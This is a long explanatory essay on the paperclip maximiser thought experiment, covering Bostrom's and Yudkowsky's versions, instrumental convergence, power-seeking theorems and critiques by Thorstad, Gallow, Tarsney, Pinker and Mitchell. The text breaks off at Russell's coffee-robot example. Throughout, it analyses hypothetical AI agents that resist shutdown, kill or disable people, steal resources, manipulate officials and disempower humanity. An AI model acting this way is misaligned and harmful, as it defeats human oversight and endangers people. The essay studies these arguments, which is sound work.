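# The paperclip maximiser: could a single-minded AI master the human world and disregard the harm it does?

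## What is the paperclip maximiser, and what was it meant to show?

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human being, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual telling, it takes over metal, energy, factories and eventually the whole planet, and people die because it has another use for the resources they live on, though it bears them no ill will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published the scenario in 2003, and it has become a standard illustration of the claim that an AI could be extremely intelligent and still pursue a goal that no human would think worth having. Critics have persistently objected that a system able to master factories, markets and people would have to understand people, and would therefore see the damage it was doing.

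### Bostrom's two passages

Bostrom (2003) mentions paperclips twice, for different purposes, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a six-page paper he describes as a cartoonish sketch. Its subject is superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect far better than the most able people at almost everything, from scientific invention and sound judgement to social skills. The agent in the story would therefore be better than humans at dealing with people.

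The first passage belongs to a list of ways in which a superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies. Bostrom writes that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. One might have the service of humanity as its highest goal and feel no wish to rebel, while another might have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. At this point in the paper, Bostrom is describing which minds are possible. He does not say how the second one came by its goal, by mistake or otherwise.

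Near the end of the paper, Bostrom considers what could go wrong. The builders might make the system serve a small group instead of everyone. Or well-meaning programmers might make a mistake in designing its goals and produce a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It would then turn the whole Earth, and after that growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom adds a subtler failure, in which the system creates a world that people now think they want but that lacks things essential to human flourishing. He concludes that people should be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it.

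In 2003 he used the scenario to argue for choosing a superintelligence's goal well, not against building one. He recommended giving it friendliness as its top goal, and argued that the overall risk would be lowest if people built it as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the story the form most people now know. An AI that manages production in a factory is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom used the story as an example of "infrastructure profusion", his term for what happens when an agent turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal. He also considered versions in which the AI has to make only a limited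 number of paperclips. Another of his examples was a machine that dismantles the solar system for computing power to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem related to the distribution of prime numbers.

The idea of that second machine has an older origin. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, with suggesting that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The textbook gives no date for the remark. Minsky's version is in one respect more striking than the paperclip maximiser, because a mathematical proof, unlike a paperclip, isn't made of physical material.

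Both stories depend on a distinction between two kinds of goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach a final goal. For someone travelling to her sister's wedding, being there is the final goal and the train ticket is an instrumental one. Minsky's machine has the proof as its final goal and wants the supercomputers only as a means. The claim that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means is called instrumental convergence, and has a separate argument. Both machines are also maximisers, which means they always pick the action with the highest expected score on their goal, and no score counts as enough. A thermostat set to 20 degrees stops heating at 20 degrees, whereas a temperature maximiser would go on heating. "Wanting" here means only that the system's choices steer towards something, and doesn't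 imply feelings.

### Yudkowsky's paperclips

Bostrom may not have been the first to use the example. On 11 March 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, mentioned in passing an AI "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for futurists. Bostrom presented his paper four and a half months later, at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July. But he must have written it earlier, and he knew Yudkowsky's work, since the paper cites two of his texts. The dates therefore do not settle who thought of the example first. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, an exchange on another mailing list, Yudkowsky also gave "making lots of paperclips" as a possible purpose for a machine mind, alongside building a stable, friendly AI.

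Who came up with the example first matters mainly because Yudkowsky later gave it a different meaning. In December 2018 he explained on Twitter that he had been thinking of a complete failure to control what a superintelligence values. The superintelligence would end up with a goal that looks random to humans, and the things that best satisfied that goal would happen to be tiny molecular structures resembling paperclips. In this version, nobody runs a paperclip factory or asks for paperclips.

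LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, has rewritten its reference entry to match. The older version, *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom with the first description. Editors later changed the credit to conversations between the two men, then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post alone, and replaced the paperclips with "molecular squiggles", according to the revision history on the Alignment Forum, a sister site. By April 2023 the entry was titled *Squiggle Maximizer*, and the editors had added a historical note saying that many people had taken the story to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, while Yudkowsky had meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal and whose internal processes settled on an arbitrary one.

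The note's account of what Yudkowsky meant depends largely on his own later recollection. In the sentence from March 2003, he wrote nothing about squiggles or how the AI acquired its goal. In 2023 he was still offering $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message in which he had set out the idea, apparently without success. The note also fails as a correction of Bostrom's readers, because Bostrom's second passage is explicitly about programmers who design the wrong goal. It seems fairest to treat Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's versions as separate thought experiments that both use paperclips.

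### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

The difference between them is worth keeping, because it concerns how a real system could come to have a goal like this.

The design mistake Bostrom describes is people giving an AI the wrong objective. They often do this by choosing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, as a school uses exam marks to stand in for learning. LessWrong cites Yudkowsky's 2008 example of an AI that maximises smiles as a proxy for human happiness, which could rework every human face into a smile or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The AI pursues exactly the objective it was given, so the fault lies in the objective. Specialists call this a failure of outer alignment.

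In Yudkowsky's version, training produces a goal that nobody chose. Developers of current AI systems mostly train a system and see what they get, rather than programming a goal into it. One common method, reinforcement learning, adjusts a system towards behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward, as when a program learns a video game by trying moves and keeping those that raise its score. The reward shapes the system's behaviour but does not specify what its trainers intended. Suppose a manufacturer trains a system on profit, and in every training example the profitable weeks are also the weeks with the most paperclips. The finished system might pursue either profit or paperclips, and its training record would look the same. If it pursues paperclips, that is a failure of inner alignment, and more careful wording of the order would not have prevented it.

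Popular retellings mostly assume that somebody gave the AI the wrong objective. In O'Connell's *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all* (2026), a stationery company's AI is told to maximise paperclip production. IFLScience's headline, *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing Us All* (2026), contains the same assumption. In an Associated Press article, published by Gulf News as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk*, an advanced AI is "told to produce" as many paper clips as possible. The article also presents the paperclip story as an illustration of Bostrom's false utopia, which he offered as a separate and subtler failure.

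These retellings are faithful enough to Bostrom's book. But they describe a machine that carries out an order too literally, like a genie in a folk tale, and an obvious objection is that a clever machine would know what the person giving the order meant. That objection doesn't apply if training has produced a goal that nobody asked for, because the machine then has no order to misunderstand.

All three pieces appeared within a fortnight in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned in protest at what he considered an irresponsible approach to building superintelligence. O'Connell reports that Coxon put the chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade at about 10 per cent. Several AI executives had also endorsed slowing development on safety grounds. Coxon conceded that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey, which may be why journalists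 turned to the paperclip maximiser, then 23 years old. O'Connell, who had spent months among Bostrom's circle a decade earlier, wrote that he had never believed the story. In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 7 October 2026), Erik J. Larson argued that such thought experiments reveal less about AI than about human intuitions and fears.

### Foreseeing harm and weighing it

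Under either account of its origin, the scenario assumes that an agent can be brilliant and still want something pointless. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, called this assumption the orthogonality thesis. It holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, so an AI that wants only paperclips could be possible and still very unlikely. Whether such an AI is even possible is disputed.

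According to LessWrong, the paperclip example works because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. A nobler goal would not remove the problem, since an AI that cared only about eliminating cancer could do so by killing every human being.

The deaths in all these stories are side effects. They result from the agent's actions but are not part of its goal, just as noise is a side effect of running a factory. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, in a line often quoted since, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The question is whether an agent could be competent enough to master the human world and still disregard what it does to the people in it. According to the competence objection, it could not, because an agent that understood so much would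 know what people want, and so would not behave like the paperclip maximiser.

Whether an AI could master the human world and disregard the harm it does depends a good deal on what "disregard" means. It can mean failing to foresee a harm, or foreseeing it and giving it no weight. A driver might soak a pedestrian because he hasn't noticed the puddle, or he might see them both, know what will happen, and drive on because slowing down would take ten seconds. People might say in either case that he ignored the pedestrian.

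A maximiser can be like the second driver. Suppose it has two plans for the coming year. The clean plan will yield 1,000,000 paperclips. The dirty plan will yield 1,100,000 and poison a river, with a 5 per cent chance that the authorities find out at the start and close the plant, leaving no paperclips. The expected yield of the dirty plan is 0.95 × 1,100,000, or 1,045,000, so the maximiser chooses it. If the chance of closure were 10 per cent, the expected yield would fall to 990,000 and it would choose the clean plan. In both cases it has predicted the poisoning correctly and taken account of how people would react, but the poisoning affects its choice only by changing the expected number of paperclips. To weigh the harm in the sense that matters here, the maximiser would have to count it against the plan even if it didn't reduce that number.

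Disregarding harm can mean failing to foresee it, or foreseeing it and giving it no weight. The competence objection has a lot of force against the first possibility, because an agent that could not predict lawsuits or angry neighbours would be bad at running an industry. Against the second, the objection must also show that an agent that knows people will suffer would care that they do. Bostrom plainly meant the second. In the same 2003 paper, he supposed that a superintelligence could help people work out what they really intended by their own requests, and that it could surpass them in moral thinking to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. He assumed from the start that the agent would have this understanding, and he located the danger in the choice of goal.

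The same ambiguity arises with much less powerful systems. In current usage, an AI agent is a language model (a system trained to predict and produce text) that has tools and acts over many steps. For example, an agent might use a web browser and a company credit card to arrange a week's travel. If it books a hotel beside a building site, it may not have known about the site, or it may have read complaints about the drilling and booked the room anyway because its instructions mentioned only the price.

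## Why would an agent that wants only paperclips seek money, suppliers and influence?

Paperclips are made from steel wire, which costs money, so an agent that wants only paperclips has an instrumental reason to want money. It has similar reasons to want machines, electricity, reliable suppliers and friendly officials. Agents with other goals would want most of the same things. The paperclip story depends on this instrumental convergence, because without it there would be little reason to expect a machine with such a harmless-sounding goal to compete with people for anything.

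### From paperclips to money and people

The agent can easily spend more time acquiring resources than making paperclips. Suppose it has £1,000, enough to buy the wire for 100,000 paperclips, but could instead invest the money in a business that doubles it every year. After ten years it would have £1,024,000, enough for 102.4 million paperclips. If those are its only two options and it doesn't mind when the paperclips are made, it will wait as long as it has more than about a one in a thousand chance of still being in business after ten years. Until then it would make no paperclips, and from outside it would look like an ordinary company with a patient owner.

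Bostrom credits Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, with pioneering this line of argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully. His later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), spells out the steps. The robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If it believes that a particular roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to stop him permanently. It also has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and lessons, and to break into computers, because more computing power would improve its play.

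The robot's goal mentions only chess, so it gives the robot no reason not to kill the roboticist. A paperclip maximiser has, if anything, a stronger reason to gather resources than the chess robot does, because every paperclip uses up metal and a game of chess uses hardly any.

Omohundro also expected such a system to spend its resources efficiently. Under his resource balance principle, an agent moves resources between the parts of its operation until a little more would be equally useful in each. If another pound spent on wire would add 100 paperclips and another pound spent on electricity would add 120, the agent should buy less wire and more electricity. By the same rule, if a planning dispute is holding up a new factory and a pound spent on legal advice would add 500 paperclips, the agent will hire a lawyer before it buys more wire.

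An agent with no interest in people could still come to want influence over them, because people own the steel, run the power stations, write the planning laws and can turn the machine off. Omohundro writes that if others have resources, a system will be motivated to take them, and he lists methods ranging from trade and manipulation to theft, domination and murder. A paperclip maximiser would choose among these according to how each affected the number of paperclips it could make. Theft brings the police, while steel mills usually welcome regular customers, so for a long time the best plan might be to buy steel and pay for it on time. Bostrom notes that an agent might also miss out on beneficial deals if potential partners could not trust it to keep its side of the bargain.

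Bostrom also explains why such good conduct might not last. An agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi could promote human welfare for as long as that was the best way to get more digits. Its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn", he writes, once it expected to get more digits by destroying the human species than by cooperating with it.

### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

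In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom lists five things that agents with a wide range of final goals would find useful: survival, an unchanged final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Influence over people is not on the list, but it helps with at least survival and resources.

Bostrom attaches conditions to most of these instrumental goals. Survival is useful to an agent whose goal extends into the future, because it can keep working towards that goal. But software can copy itself, so a paperclip maximiser might accept losing a particular computer if something that wanted paperclips was still running elsewhere. It would want to keep its goal because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that instrumental rationality requires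 an agent to preserve its goals. More intelligence generally leads to better decisions, but it takes time and effort to gain, and an agent with access to good advisers may not need it. Bostrom's example of a falling need for intelligence is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain.

New technology also has drawbacks, including the time and effort needed to learn to use it. Of these goals, gathering resources has the fewest limits, at least for an agent with advanced technology and no serious rivals. Such an agent could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including making spare copies of itself and building defences around whatever it cares about. If it could build a spacecraft that made copies of itself, one successful launch would eventually bring in the resources of many star systems, so expanding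 could be worthwhile even if each extra star system were of little use. Bostrom adds that agents without easy ways of gathering resources, or in competition with others of similar power, may find that gathering more isn't worth the effort.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that willpower might hold in check. He points out that filling in a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

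Omohundro also argued that advanced systems would tend to become maximisers whatever they were like at the start. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript posted in 2009 of a talk he gave in March 2008, he describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. That person could spend all their money travelling in circles and be no better off by their own standards. He argued that a system that could rewrite itself would look for and remove such weaknesses, and would end up behaving as if it maximised the expected value of a score.

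Bostrom is more cautious, since an agent that never expects to meet anyone who will exploit its inconsistencies has little to gain by removing them. Even if Omohundro is right, the score could combine many concerns, as in his example of a robot that has to weigh chess against draughts. The paperclip maximiser is a maximiser by definition, so only a wider claim about AI systems in general requires an argument like this one.

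### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mainly in words. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the claim. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function represents a goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

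They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent that starts there could do on average across a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here s is the state and R is a reward function drawn from a range of possible ones. V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting in s can expect under R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent has no control over where it starts. E is the average over the possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. Money gives an agent power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and physical restraint takes power away.

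A small example shows why an agent tends to do better by avoiding shutdown. Suppose it can either accept shutdown, which is permanent, or stay on and choose one of three other permanent outcomes: running a factory, a farm or a library. There are 24 ways to rank these four outcomes from best to worst. Shutdown comes first in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. If staying on gave the agent a thousand outcomes to choose from, shutdown would come first in only one in 1,001 rankings.

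The power formula gives a similar result. If each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one such reward. An agent that stays on can pick the best of three outcomes, whose reward averages 3/4.

Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems, which apply to any reward function and cover every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, at least as many of those reassignments favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up in any one permanent state. Such models often represent shutdown as a permanent state, so far-sighted optimal agents will tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour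 staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

The same mathematics can also give an agent reason to leave things alone. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break the vase straight away, because that would reduce the robot's options.

The results in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cover only agents that choose perfectly, which trained systems in complicated environments rarely do. "Most" refers to a count of reassignments, and a footnote concedes that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice. The main limit is that the proofs about shutdown do not extend to conquest. The paper conjectures that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but says it is not yet formally understood if, when or why power-seeking would disempower other agents.

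The paperclip maximiser's goal is known, so its behaviour can be predicted without the theorem. There will usually be more paperclips if it keeps running. The counting is meant for the harder case where people don't know an AI's goal and want to know whether they should worry anyway.

### Useful things that most agents would not seize

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind conflate three claims that need separate support. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money and power, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power over its future. Bostrom's definition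 of instrumental convergence moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit in one sentence. Thorstad argues that a case for catastrophe also needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that the leading arguments don't establish it.

Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would undoubtedly help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to keep receiving a monthly salary. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Many people pursue money or power, but far fewer seriously harm others to get them. Hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing, whatever their chances of success.

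In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that an agent may not pursue something useful to it, even when it has no scruples about doing so. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources or improve its own mind first, since that would delay the milk. Nate Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and asks whether the existing accounts could support a dangerous form of convergence.

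Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would be likely to make. He finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, the other items on Bostrom's list. The result depends on how probable each possible desire is assumed to be. In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow defended his method as the most natural one he could come up with, and asked anyone who objected to say which probability distribution they would use.

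Thorstad considers the objection that an AI could lack the values that restrain him in the bank example. He replies that ordinary misalignment would not be enough to make an AI dangerous on the scale of world takeover. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goal, but it would hardly take over the world. To be that dangerous, a system would have to give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity (which he calls catastrophic underweighting) or care about something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss (rapid swamping).

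Many AI systems have learned the wrong goal. Designers trained one to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad objects that many of these systems were very simple, and he expects a system trained on a vast range of human writing to make such mistakes less often and less badly. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It replied that it would not, and that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives.

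This is fairly good evidence that the model could recognise the plan as wrong, but weaker evidence of what a system would do with tools, weeks to work and nobody asking whether its plan was ethical. The model also rejected the question's premise, because an agent that wants to end suffering has an aim besides a quick cure. So the reply supports Thorstad's view that language models pick up several values from human writing, but it doesn't apply to an agent that really has only one.

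### Dreamland

Thorstad also has three objections to the theorem. First, he argues that if an AI is already set on disempowering humanity, its resistance to shutdown helps to explain why people couldn't stop it, but doesn't show that it would have that aim to begin with. Second, an agent that seeks power in the technical sense needn't seek to disempower humanity, because it might want a better position from which to benefit humanity or save the whales. Third, a preference for keeping options open needn't be hostile. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

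His best-known counterexample in the paper replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but once it enters Dreamland it can never leave.

In the small case above, an agent that stayed on could reach three outcomes. If ten harmless Dreamland outcomes replace shutdown, there are thirteen outcomes in total. If each is equally likely to be the best, a Dreamland outcome comes first in ten thirteenths of the possible rankings, or about 77 per cent. The same method that gave a three-to-one majority for staying on now gives a ten-to-three majority for Dreamland.

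Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If people who rely on the theorem accept the result, they could make AI systems safe simply by telling them about Dreamland. If they reply that any sophisticated agent would see that the ten outcomes are much alike and value them about equally, they give up the counting of outcomes that made shutdown look unattractive. He has considerable sympathy for this reply.

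It seems right to count Dreamland's ten outcomes as one for a paperclip maximiser, which would avoid them all for the same reason, that none contains any new paperclips. The number of outcomes makes no difference to it because it cares about only one feature of them. But counting this way requires knowing the agent's goal, and the counting was supposed to work without that knowledge.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it might do if they were shuffled. He supposes that he meets an old lady who wants to cross the road. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Across all the ways of assigning those four values to the four outcomes, helping her ranks highest in only a quarter. A crime ranks highest in the other three quarters, the same proportion that favoured resisting shutdown.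 Yet nobody would conclude that Thorstad is lucky not to be a criminal, because the process that gave him his values was nothing like a random shuffle.

The same is true of training, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their footnote. If training favours some values over others, a count that treats every reassignment alike can't predict which values an AI will have. Thorstad goes further and suggests that a superintelligence would need much less than a perfect capacity for moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. According to the orthogonality thesis, however, an agent could reach that conclusion without acting on it.

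### When near-total power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, and tries to save what he thinks is true in the idea. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. By the simplest of his four definitions, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can do everything it could do in the other, and something else as well.

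He proves that an agent that maximises expected value and has randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position in that sense. If the extra ability extends in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually fits the definition, because a destroyed agent can do nothing further, while a surviving agent can either act or choose to do nothing. Information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it.

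In most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof uses two positions, which can be illustrated with four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/6.

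One position might let an agent rule out one of four outcomes, while another lets it make one of them more likely. An agent that is content with every outcome except one will prefer to rule that one out, because this guarantees a good result, while boosting another outcome would give it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome will prefer to boost it, because this gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. The two agents disagree about which position is more powerful, though both views are reasonable.

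The disagreement shrinks as the available power grows. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected value could do better than that, whatever it wanted, and near-absolute power would be almost as good. So instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-total control. Even that agent wouldn't seek power if its prospects were already very good without more, or if the attempt would sacrifice too much of what it wants. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power usually carries great risks.

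Tarsney acknowledges that he has no argument that real AI systems will have anything like randomly generated goals. He also points out that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. If a group of very deferential friends order a pizza together, each may have the power to choose any topping, because the others would go along with it. But when people want different things and won't defer to one another, power is likely to be at least partly competitive.

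The prediction is stronger in the paperclip story, because the agent is a superintelligence that could outwit or overpower everyone else, and its goal conflicts with almost every other use of the Earth's materials. Tarsney thinks the prediction is weak when an agent is surrounded by many others, as an AI managing one stationery company would be by rivals, courts, banks and tax inspectors.

### An agent with one value

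Agents with several values are the most likely to find something useful and still not seize it. Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. Bostrom gave the paperclip maximiser only one value, so it cares about none of these. Only practical considerations could deter it, such as the risk of arrest and the time the robbery would take, and it would weigh each by how many paperclips it stood to lose.

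An agent will do something harmful if G is greater than w × H. Here G is the number of extra paperclips it expects from the act, after allowing for the chance of failure and for how people will respond. H is the amount of harm, and w is the number of paperclips the agent would give up to prevent one unit of harm. For a decent person w is enormous, and for some kinds of harm perhaps no number of paperclips would be enough. For the paperclip maximiser w is zero, so it will do the harmful thing whenever it expects to gain any paperclips.

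The stipulation also answers one of Gallow's objections. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would be more likely to seek resources because the costs of getting them would be low. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. That is a fair reply when we don't know what the agent wants, but we do know what the paperclip maximiser wants, and human deaths are not in themselves a cost to it.

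For this agent, then, there is little difference between Thorstad's claims. It would pursue power whenever it expected that doing so would lead to more paperclips, and it would disempower humanity if it could do so safely and gain by it. Thorstad's criticism still holds against anyone who generalises from the paperclip maximiser to all AI systems, because that argument relies mostly on a stipulation that may not fit them.

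A second value would not necessarily make an agent safe. Omohundro recommended that builders give such systems cooperative goals and that societies constrain them with laws and enforcement, as they do with dangerous people. But much depends on how heavily the agent weighs the added concern, as Thorstad's idea of rapid swamping implies. Suppose an agent adds up its concerns as the formula describes, and counts each human death as equal to the loss of a million paperclips. It would count the deaths of all eight billion people as a loss of 8 × 10¹⁵ paperclips. About a third of the Earth's mass is iron, enough for more than 10²⁷ paperclips weighing a gram each. If the agent could use all that iron, it would go ahead with a plan that killed everyone unless it valued each person at more than 10¹⁷ paperclips.

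## Could it run supply chains, markets and negotiations without foreseeing the harm it does?

A paperclip maximiser would have to buy wire, borrow money and persuade people to work for it before it could extract the Earth's iron. Several critics think the story fails here, because a machine skilled enough to do that could not also be as stupid as the rest of the story seems to require.

### Brilliant and stupid at once

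The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the paperclip scenario self-refuting in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in a passage that also appears in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He says this because it assumes an AI brilliant enough to turn one element into another and rewire people's brains, "yet so imbecilic" that it causes a disaster by misunderstanding something simple. He also finds it absurd that people would give a machine such power without testing it, but that objection concerns human judgement.

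Pinker argues that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means in context, so engineers could hardly leave these abilities out of an intelligent machine. His example of a machine that lacks the second ability is the robot in the television comedy *Get Smart*, which hears "Grab the waiter" and lifts the maître d' over its head. A robot that misunderstood instructions like this couldn't run a restaurant, let alone a steel industry.

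Another of his examples fits the charge less well. An AI with the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam might flood a town, "not caring about the people who drowned". If the AI opened the gates because it didn't know the town was there, it managed the dam badly. If it knew about the town and opened them anyway, it made no mistake about the water level, and "not caring" describes this second case better. In a later remark, relayed by ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker calls a system that pursues one goal while "oblivious to every other goal" artificially stupid. This is ambiguous in the same way, because an oblivious system may not know about other people's goals, or may know about them and be unmoved.

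Pinker also argues, within a few pages of his other argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He uses this against people who fear that clever machines would want to dominate. But if goals are extraneous to intelligence, as he puts it, then so is the goal of keeping the townspeople alive. He could answer that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals. A paperclip maximiser would balance wire against electricity and speed against the risk of arrest, but only to make more paperclips, and skill at balancing wouldn't give it any other goal.

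Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, takes the argument further in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). In an example of Stuart Russell's, a superintelligent climate control system is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell replies that common sense, values and social judgement would temper the machine's pursuit of its objective, and that general intelligence cannot exist without them. She argues that people's emotions, desires and sense of self are hard to separate from their intelligence, and that even their supposed irrational biases may help them to function as social beings. She acknowledges that she can't prove this.

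She draws partly on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered, "perhaps not". People can't load numbers into their own neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might have no better access to its own circuits. So a machine with human wisdom might lack a computer's speed and precision. This seems a weak point against the paperclip maximiser, since the machine could use a calculator, as people who can't add fast do.

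Mitchell's 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, says most discussions imagine a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task but lacks humanlike common sense and relies on people to insert its goals. She finds no support in current psychology or neuroscience for the idea that intelligence could work this way. She thinks a generally intelligent system is much more likely to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

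Erik J. Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* also raises doubts about common sense. Larson describes human intelligence as a web of best guesses that people make from context and experience, a kind of reasoning called abduction. A buyer uses it when she notices that a supplier's lorries have come late three Mondays running and guesses that the weekend shift is in trouble. Larson says nobody has any idea how to program abduction. He mainly argues that no machine capable of it is on the way, but his argument also links competence to common sense, because a system that couldn't make guesses like the buyer's would be hopeless at purchasing.

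Larson opens his essay for Engelsberg Ideas with a puzzle about conscious experience from the philosopher Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. Leibniz concluded that a visitor walking around inside would find parts pushing against one another and nothing to explain a perception. The competence objection doesn't depend on solving this puzzle, because an agent could forecast a strike correctly whether or not it felt anything.

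### The robot that fetches coffee

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. Russell answered LeCun in a public online argument, using an example small enough to work through by hand.

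Suppose a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a 1 per cent chance that a person nearby will switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Pressing the button raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 99 per cent to 100 per cent, so pressing is the best policy even if the robot has no hatred, ambition or instinct for survival.

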